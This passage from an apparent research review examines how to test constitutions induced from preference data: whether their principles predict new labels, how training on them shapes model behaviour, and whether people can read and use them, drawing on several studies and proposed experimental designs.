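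Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas (average NSG 6.0%) and most on diabetes diagnosis (42.8%). Choosing between two chat responses often involves a value judgement, so the moral dilemma figure may be the better guide for induced constitutions, but nobody has run this test on preference pairs.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 4.3 points in each of the five families. They interpret this drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

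By the same figures, the outsiders' explanations kept between 88% and 95% of the gain. A discoverer is also an outsider explaining choices it didn't make, so this is an encouraging sign that induced principles can predict new choices. It is less encouraging about their faithfulness, because a plausible reason with no connection to the original decision can predict new choices almost as well as the model's own account.

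Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the output range of a piece of code as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts, when the correct range was 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names were the main cause.

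The researchers then asked another model to predict, from the conversation, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading the first model's internal activity did not improve these predictions. Models trained on the results of earlier edits did become better at predicting how new edits would change their own behaviour, although training them to explain that behaviour gave mixed results. Common sense is a poor guide to behaviour as odd as Gemma's error, so tests should include some of the labelling model's strangest choices, where a plausible principle is most likely to be wrong.

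### Reporting decision weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that models can report what drives their choices. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision, such as choosing a flat, and gave each character random weights for five attributes. One character might strongly prefer low ceilings and care little about natural light. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character but never showed the models the weights.

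They then used new choices to estimate the weights that the models had learned, and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. When reporting, the models could not copy the weights from their training data or see their own choices. They also could not guess the weights from common sense, because the weights were random.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
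|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training to report weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved reports about characters whose preferences the models had never learned, where they relied on their existing assumptions. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

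Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning on the choices may also have taught the models to describe the preferences correctly. An accurate report is useful to a tester either way, but a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. The task was also easier than discovering a constitution, because the researchers named the five attributes in advance.

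Their method would work as a check on a constitution when the labelling model is still available. The tester asks that model how much weight it gives each consideration on the list, then compares its answers with weights estimated from its choices on new pairs. Where the two sets of weights differ, editing the responses in those pairs can show which is right.

### What training does with a principle

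A principle can describe people's preferences well and still have little influence on a model trained on it. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined both in *C3AI*. They collected 185 principles from AI research and psychology, then had a language model use each one to choose between responses in 1,800 conversations for which people's choices were known. On average, the model's choices matched people's 57.8% of the time.

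Positive wording ("choose the response that is most reliable") raised the odds of a match by 27% compared with negative wording ("least unreliable"), or about six percentage points at match rates like these. Principles about ethics, freedoms and rights did best of the six groups the researchers identified, and principles about neutrality and caution did worst.

Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B on 11,230 conversations, using labels based on 58 principles from Anthropic's original constitution. They generated responses to 300 new prompts with both the trained model and the model they started from. For each principle, a separate copy of Llama-3-8B chose which of the two responses followed that principle better.

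| Principle | How often the trained model won |
|---|---|
| Non-aggression | 63% |
| Caution about medical advice | 62% |
| Respect for human rights | 34% |
| Friendly response | 26% |
| Humanity first | 25% |
| Average over all 58 | 46% |

The trained model did best on negatively worded principles about caution, and most of those it did worst on were positive, abstract ones about ethics and rights. People's choices showed nearly the opposite pattern. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow clear rules about behaviour more easily. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the principle with the lowest win rate (23%) was a negatively worded one about ethical sensitivity.

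A low win rate doesn't always mean the model failed to learn the principle. The original model may already have followed it well, or training on the other principles may have worked against it. If each conversation used one principle, each of the 58 principles determined only about 190 labels. The test prompts also came from a dataset about harmful requests, where caution is often relevant and a principle such as "humanity first" is hard to apply. To isolate the effect of one principle, the researchers would have to train a second model without it.

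### Two constitutions, two models

Bell and colleagues trained models on two constitutions, which makes cause and effect easier to see. One came from ordinary ICAI and contained ten principles about style and helpfulness, such as "Directly answers the user's specific request". The other came from their method, GCAI, which draws on people's written reasons and survey statements. It included principles about impartiality and avoiding harmful information.

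Both models started from Mistral-7B and were trained with the same version of constitutional AI. A related model supplied revised answers to 2,000 prompts designed to draw out unsafe behaviour, and GPT-4.1-mini chose between pairs of responses to 4,000 prompts.

The two models scored almost the same on standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the GCAI model scored 62.4% and the ICAI model 62.1%. On BBQ, a test of social bias, they scored 42.3% and 42.7%. But their responses to 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers were very different.

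| Theme in the response | GCAI model | ICAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces harm or redirects the user | 75% | 37% |
| Raises ethical considerations | 42% | 16% |
| Makes harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |

The differences match what the two lists contain, and the 26-point gap in harmful suggestions is probably too large to come from the choice of test prompts. The guidelines for revising answers included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests for both models, so the ICAI model made harmful suggestions despite some training against them.

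The experiment has two weaknesses. Bell and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so we can't tell how much two models trained on the same constitution would differ. They also classified the responses themselves, and they don't report hiding which model wrote each one. The experiment is still good evidence that the contents of a constitution affect a model trained on it, and that general benchmarks can miss the effect.

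### The missing comparison

Neither experiment tests whether an induced constitution preserves what a model would have learned from the original preferences. The ICAI constitution came from HelpSteer2, but Bell and colleagues did not train a model on the HelpSteer2 labels. A model trained on those labels might have made just as many harmful suggestions, in which case the constitution would have represented the data well. Or it might have made far fewer because people's choices contained a preference for safety that the ten principles left out.

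A tester could train several models from the same starting point, with the same pairs and method, changing only the labels. The tester would train the reference model on the original labels and use each of the others to answer a separate question.

| Labels for the other model | What its difference from the reference model measures |
|---|---|
| Original labels, with a new random seed | Variation between training runs |
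| Verdicts of a judge with the constitution | What the constitution and judge lost or added |
| Verdicts of the same judge without the constitution | How far the judge's own preferences would have sufficed |
| Original labels, some reversed at random | The effect of noisier labels |

The last row is necessary because a constitution that reproduces 65% of the labels gets 35% of them wrong. Random errors weaken what a model learns, while systematic errors can lead it to learn different preferences. A model trained on the original labels with 35% reversed at random has equally inaccurate labels but no systematic error. If the model trained on the constitution's labels differs from the reference model much more than this control does, the constitution or its judge has changed the content of the preferences.

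The tester would then compare all the models on new prompts, including kinds that are rare in the dataset. Community Alignment would be a demanding test, because a model trained on its labels could pick up their bias against sustainability, while a model trained on a constitution that doesn't mention sustainability might not. In that case, the model trained on the constitution would be better to use, but the constitution would have failed to describe what a model learns from the data.

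## Testing whether people can read and use the principles

In nearly all the checks so far, language models read the principles. But a constitution is meant for people to inspect, so a list that only a model can apply defeats its purpose.

A constitution can be readable in three senses. The text may be easy to read, with short sentences and familiar words. People may approve of it and want AI systems to follow it. Or they may be able to use it to predict which response the labellers preferred. A constitution can have some of these qualities without the others. "Select the better response" is easy to read and hard to object to, but doesn't help anyone predict a label. "Reject the response that refuses the request" would predict many LMArena votes, but few people would approve of it as a rule.

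Having people use the principles to predict new labels tests explanation most directly, because someone who understands what the labels favour should be able to anticipate new ones. But accurate predictions, whether from people or a model, don't show that the principles influenced the labellers.

### Asking people to predict the labels

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes a careful version of this test for explanations of machine-learning models. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test examples and measured how well people predicted without explanations. They also required an answer on every item, so that an explanation could not look good by applying only to a few easy cases. The test has four steps when adapted to a constitution.

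1. The tester sets aside pairs that played no part in producing the constitution, preferably ones on which several labellers agreed.
2. All readers study the same few labelled pairs. The tester then randomly gives some readers the constitution, others a list of equal length from a different dataset, and the rest no list.
3. Readers predict the label on every held-out pair. The instructions ask for the labellers' choice, not the reader's own.
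4. The tester compares the groups' accuracy and the time they took.

The constitution's contribution is the difference in accuracy between readers who had it and readers who had no list. The unrelated list shows whether consulting any list changes people's answers, perhaps by making them read more carefully.

Hase and Bansal instead tested the same people before and after showing them explanations. Those people studied the examples and answered the same questions twice, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Comparing separate groups avoids this problem.

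The group without a list is essential because readers often share the labellers' tastes and may predict their preferences without help. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) describes a similar problem in a test where people predicted how a model would classify reviews. The researchers repeatedly told participants to simulate the model rather than apply their own criteria, but participants may still have been able to solve the task on their own.

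Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of cases where the model was right and wrong, so that knowing the true answer didn't help people predict the model's output. For preferences, the tester could include equal numbers of pairs where most people's own choice matches the label and pairs where it doesn't. The second kind will contain many careless or arbitrary labels, which no constitution could predict, so the tester should also report results for an ordinary mix of pairs.

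Detecting small gains takes many participants. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, planned for 50 people per group and 20 test items per person, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. On ordinary preference data, constitutions often change an LLM judge's accuracy by only a point or two. By the same calculation, detecting a two-point gain would take more than 900 people per group. Starting with a dataset of unusual preferences, where a good constitution should help more, would require fewer people.

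Three recent studies consider how readable induced constitutions are, but none ran this test. Clifford and colleagues discuss human interpretability only qualitatively and call it hard to measure. Roy and colleagues had language models check the wording of criteria. Bell and colleagues surveyed 101 people but did not ask them to predict labels. The closest evidence comes from research on other kinds of explanation.

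### What people learn from explanations

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods with 32 trained undergraduates, who predicted how models would classify film reviews and records of people's incomes. Of the ten combinations of method and data, only LIME on the income data produced a statistically significant improvement. LIME estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, and it raised accuracy by about 11 points from an average baseline of 71%. The confidence intervals were wide, so some of the other methods may have helped moderately.

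Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Higher ratings did not reliably go with more accurate predictions. On the film reviews, predictions were somewhere between 2.9 points less accurate and 5.2 points more accurate when an explanation was rated 5 out of 7 instead of 4.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit examples and watch how a model's predictions and explanations changed. They later predicted its outputs only slightly better than chance, and the explanations did not help, even with linear models, which add up a weight for each word. A majority vote over principles also adds up simple contributions, so a flat list of principles may be harder to use than it looks.

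Baer and colleagues examined how much the correctness of an explanation matters. They showed 200 people abstract curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The AI sorted each curve by one short stretch, which contained either a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked that stretch with varying accuracy. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 without.

| Overlap between heatmap and true region | Mean accuracy | People who named the right rule |
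|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Many participants predicted labels at close to chance accuracy even with perfect heatmaps, so a constitution may still be correct when readers fail to predict labels from it. Accurate predictions also did not always mean that participants understood the rule. Of the 23 people who got at least 80% of their predictions right with perfect heatmaps, only 12 could name the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern.

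People's own sense of understanding was a worse guide. In the group with the least accurate heatmaps, predictions were barely better than guessing, yet 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heatmaps.

Principles in plain English should be easier to grasp than heatmaps on unlabelled curves, so these percentages may not carry over to constitutions, but the design would. A tester could replace three of a constitution's ten principles with plausible but wrong ones and give the altered list to another group. If that group predicts just as well as the group given the original list, readers were probably not relying on the replaced principles.

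### A checklist for single principles

Before paying for a study with people, a tester can look for principles that are likely to confuse them. Roy and colleagues define five properties of a well-formed criterion, which the questions below adapt for a human reader. The second example is invented, and the other four come from published constitutions.

| Property | Question to ask | A principle that has trouble |
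|---|---|---|
| One behaviour | Could a response do only part of what it asks? | "Use polite, informative language without oversimplification" |
| No internal contradiction | Can a single response satisfy every part? | "Be as brief as possible and leave nothing out" |
| Observable | Can a reader judge it from the prompt and response? | "Select the response that is scientifically accurate" |
| Concrete enough to apply | Could two readers agree on what would satisfy it? | "Consistently demonstrate a high level of intelligence and knowledge" |
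| Clear scope | Does a reader know when it applies? | "Select the response that emphasizes mood-setting elements" |

A principle that fails a question needs another look, but it may still be true. Labellers may well have cared about scientific accuracy, even though readers need outside knowledge to judge it. Giving readers a reference answer would solve this. The principle about being polite and informative should be split, and the one about mood should specify whether it covers anything besides stories.

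Roy and colleagues had three language models pass or fail each criterion on the five properties and took the majority verdict. ICAI principles passed an average of 3.44, but the ICAI lists were so short that this average covers only nine principles. A well-formed principle is easier to test but no more likely to be right. Criteria from AutoRule, another method in the audit, passed an average of only 2.12, yet judges who used them reproduced slightly more labels. When Roy and colleagues selected their own criteria for agreement with people's preferences, judges became more accurate, but the structural score fell from 4.21 to 3.83.

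The checklist also can't detect conflicts between principles. The constitution produced by GCAI, Bell and colleagues' method, favours "natural and authentic expression over rigid structural constraints" but also calls for step-by-step instructions. Each principle may be clear enough by itself, but together they give conflicting advice to a reader choosing between a chatty recipe and a numbered one.

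### Approval of the whole list

Bell and colleagues recruited 101 adults in the United States to evaluate two ten-principle constitutions, one from GCAI and one from ordinary ICAI. They showed 51 of the participants both constitutions in full, in random order, and asked which was better in five respects.

| Question | GCAI | ICAI | Neither | GCAI's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 | 80% |
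| Governing AI for the US population | 40 | 10 | 1 | 80% |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 | 96% |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 | 74% |
| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 | 71% |

The other 50 participants each rated six principles individually, three from each constitution, on five-point scales. GCAI's advantage disappeared in these ratings, and the ICAI principles averaged slightly higher on all nine questions, including moral grounding (3.96 against 3.90), though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

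The paper's text reports no significant difference on six of the seven evaluative dimensions, but its table suggests two exceptions rather than one. The ICAI principles scored 0.25 points higher than the GCAI principles on fairness (interval 0.07 to 0.43) and 0.18 points higher on "faithfulness" (interval 0.01 to 0.35). The faithfulness result is marginal and could easily be chance among nine comparisons.

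Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. This may be because people notice what a list leaves out only when they see the whole list. Half of the ICAI principles are about giving detail, elaboration or explanation, and none mentions harm or bias. "Directly answer the user's specific request" had the highest average rating of all 20 principles, but a list made up only of such principles looks incomplete beside one that covers ethics. Participants' comments support this explanation, since factuality was the most common reason they gave for their personal preferences, yet the principle about factual accuracy ranked only tenth when people rated the principles one at a time.

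This approval isn't evidence that GCAI's constitution explains the HelpSteer2 labels better. Participants never saw the preference pairs, and they were asked what they wanted from AI, not what the labellers had favoured. Half of GCAI's principles also came from a different dataset, the PRISM survey. Bell and colleagues don't say which ones, but the principles about bias and harm probably came from PRISM, since the HelpSteer2 annotators rarely mentioned ethics or fairness in their reasons. Participants may therefore have preferred the GCAI list largely for principles that had little to do with the labels. This isn't a flaw if the aim is a constitution with public support, as it was for Bell and colleagues.

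The word "faithfulness" could also mislead a reader, because the survey calls a principle faithful if it resists being "distorted, co-opted, or warped" against its original intent. A principle could score 5 out of 5 on that scale without having influenced any label.

### Brevity and precision

A short principle is easy to read but often leaves out the conditions under which it holds. Two principles that Clifford and colleagues derived from AlpacaEval show this trade-off. Ordinary ICAI produced "Select the response that provides more detailed actionable steps". ICAI+, which rewrites principles based on their errors, produced one that favours actionable steps for implementing instructions "unless the prompt explicitly requests general concepts or product recommendations". A reader might apply them to three invented requests as follows.

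| Request | Response A | Response B | Short principle | Longer principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I descale a kettle? | General advice | Numbered steps | B | B |
| Which kettle should I buy? | Names two kettles | Steps for comparing kettles | B | The exception applies |
| Why do kettles get limescale? | Explains the chemistry | Explains briefly, then gives steps for removing it | B | Unclear |

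The longer principle avoids an implausible verdict on the second request. But its wording doesn't make clear whether the exception means that A should win or only that the principle no longer applies. On the third request, the reader also has to decide whether a "why" question explicitly asks for general concepts.

Putting the condition first would reduce this work: "If the user asks how to do something, prefer the response with actionable steps." This version is shorter and clearer in scope than the ICAI+ principle, but it is a new principle, so the tester has to check it on held-out pairs.

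Clifford and colleagues link the added complexity to the slight fall in their annotator models' raw agreement on whether a principle applies. People may handle exceptions better because they can see the user's prompt, which those models could not.

A shorter version isn't necessarily more usable. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, measured how long people took to work out what a model would predict. They also compared four common stand-ins for interpretability, such as the number of features in a model and the length of the path through a decision tree. The best model by one measure could rank poorly by another, and the measure that best matched the results from people varied by dataset. They also cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. For the kettle principles, the tester could give each version to a separate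 group and compare the groups' speed and accuracy, especially on pairs where the exception matters.

### How many principles a reader can use

Clifford and colleagues chose 30 principles because accuracy gains with ICAI+ became marginal after 20 to 30. They measured accuracy by majority vote. A computer can count votes from 30 principles as easily as from five, but a person has to read the list, decide which principles apply and weigh them.

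Refinement makes the principles harder for people to read and use. In the two AlpacaEval lists that Clifford and colleagues print as their main example, the first ten ICAI principles average 9 words and the first ten ICAI+ principles average nearly 17. At those lengths, a list of 30 principles would be about 270 words for ICAI and 500 for ICAI+. Refined principles also apply more often. At the average coverage of each kind, about five of 30 ICAI principles apply to a typical pair, compared with about 15 of 30 ICAI+ principles. The refined list works better for a majority vote, but a person using it has to make about three times as many judgments.

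In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022), people struggled to match descriptions of situations to named principles, and did better with eight to choose from than with 13. Guessing correctly is also easier with fewer options, so not all of the improvement reflects better understanding. Participants did well on "friendliness", possibly because they chose it whenever the other principles confused them. Readers of a constitution might fall back on a broad principle about helpfulness in the same way. Asking them which principle they used for each prediction would show whether they do.

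The easiest way to shorten a list is to remove repetition. When Clifford and colleagues selected ICAI+ principles by correct minus incorrect votes, five of the first ten favoured specific details or concrete examples, each with different exceptions. Their greedy method, which looks for principles that correct one another's errors, produced a more varied list. Majority-vote accuracy on test pairs was almost the same for both methods (65.9% and 65.8%), so it would not have shown which list a reader could learn more from.

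The right length also depends on whether readers can consult the list. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned from 16 examples when they made their predictions. An auditor who checks disputed pairs can keep 30 principles at hand, but someone who wants a general idea of what a dataset rewards has to remember them. A tester could run the prediction test with and without the list at hand, using lists of 5, 10, 20 and 30 principles, and give readers the shortest list beyond which their accuracy stops improving.
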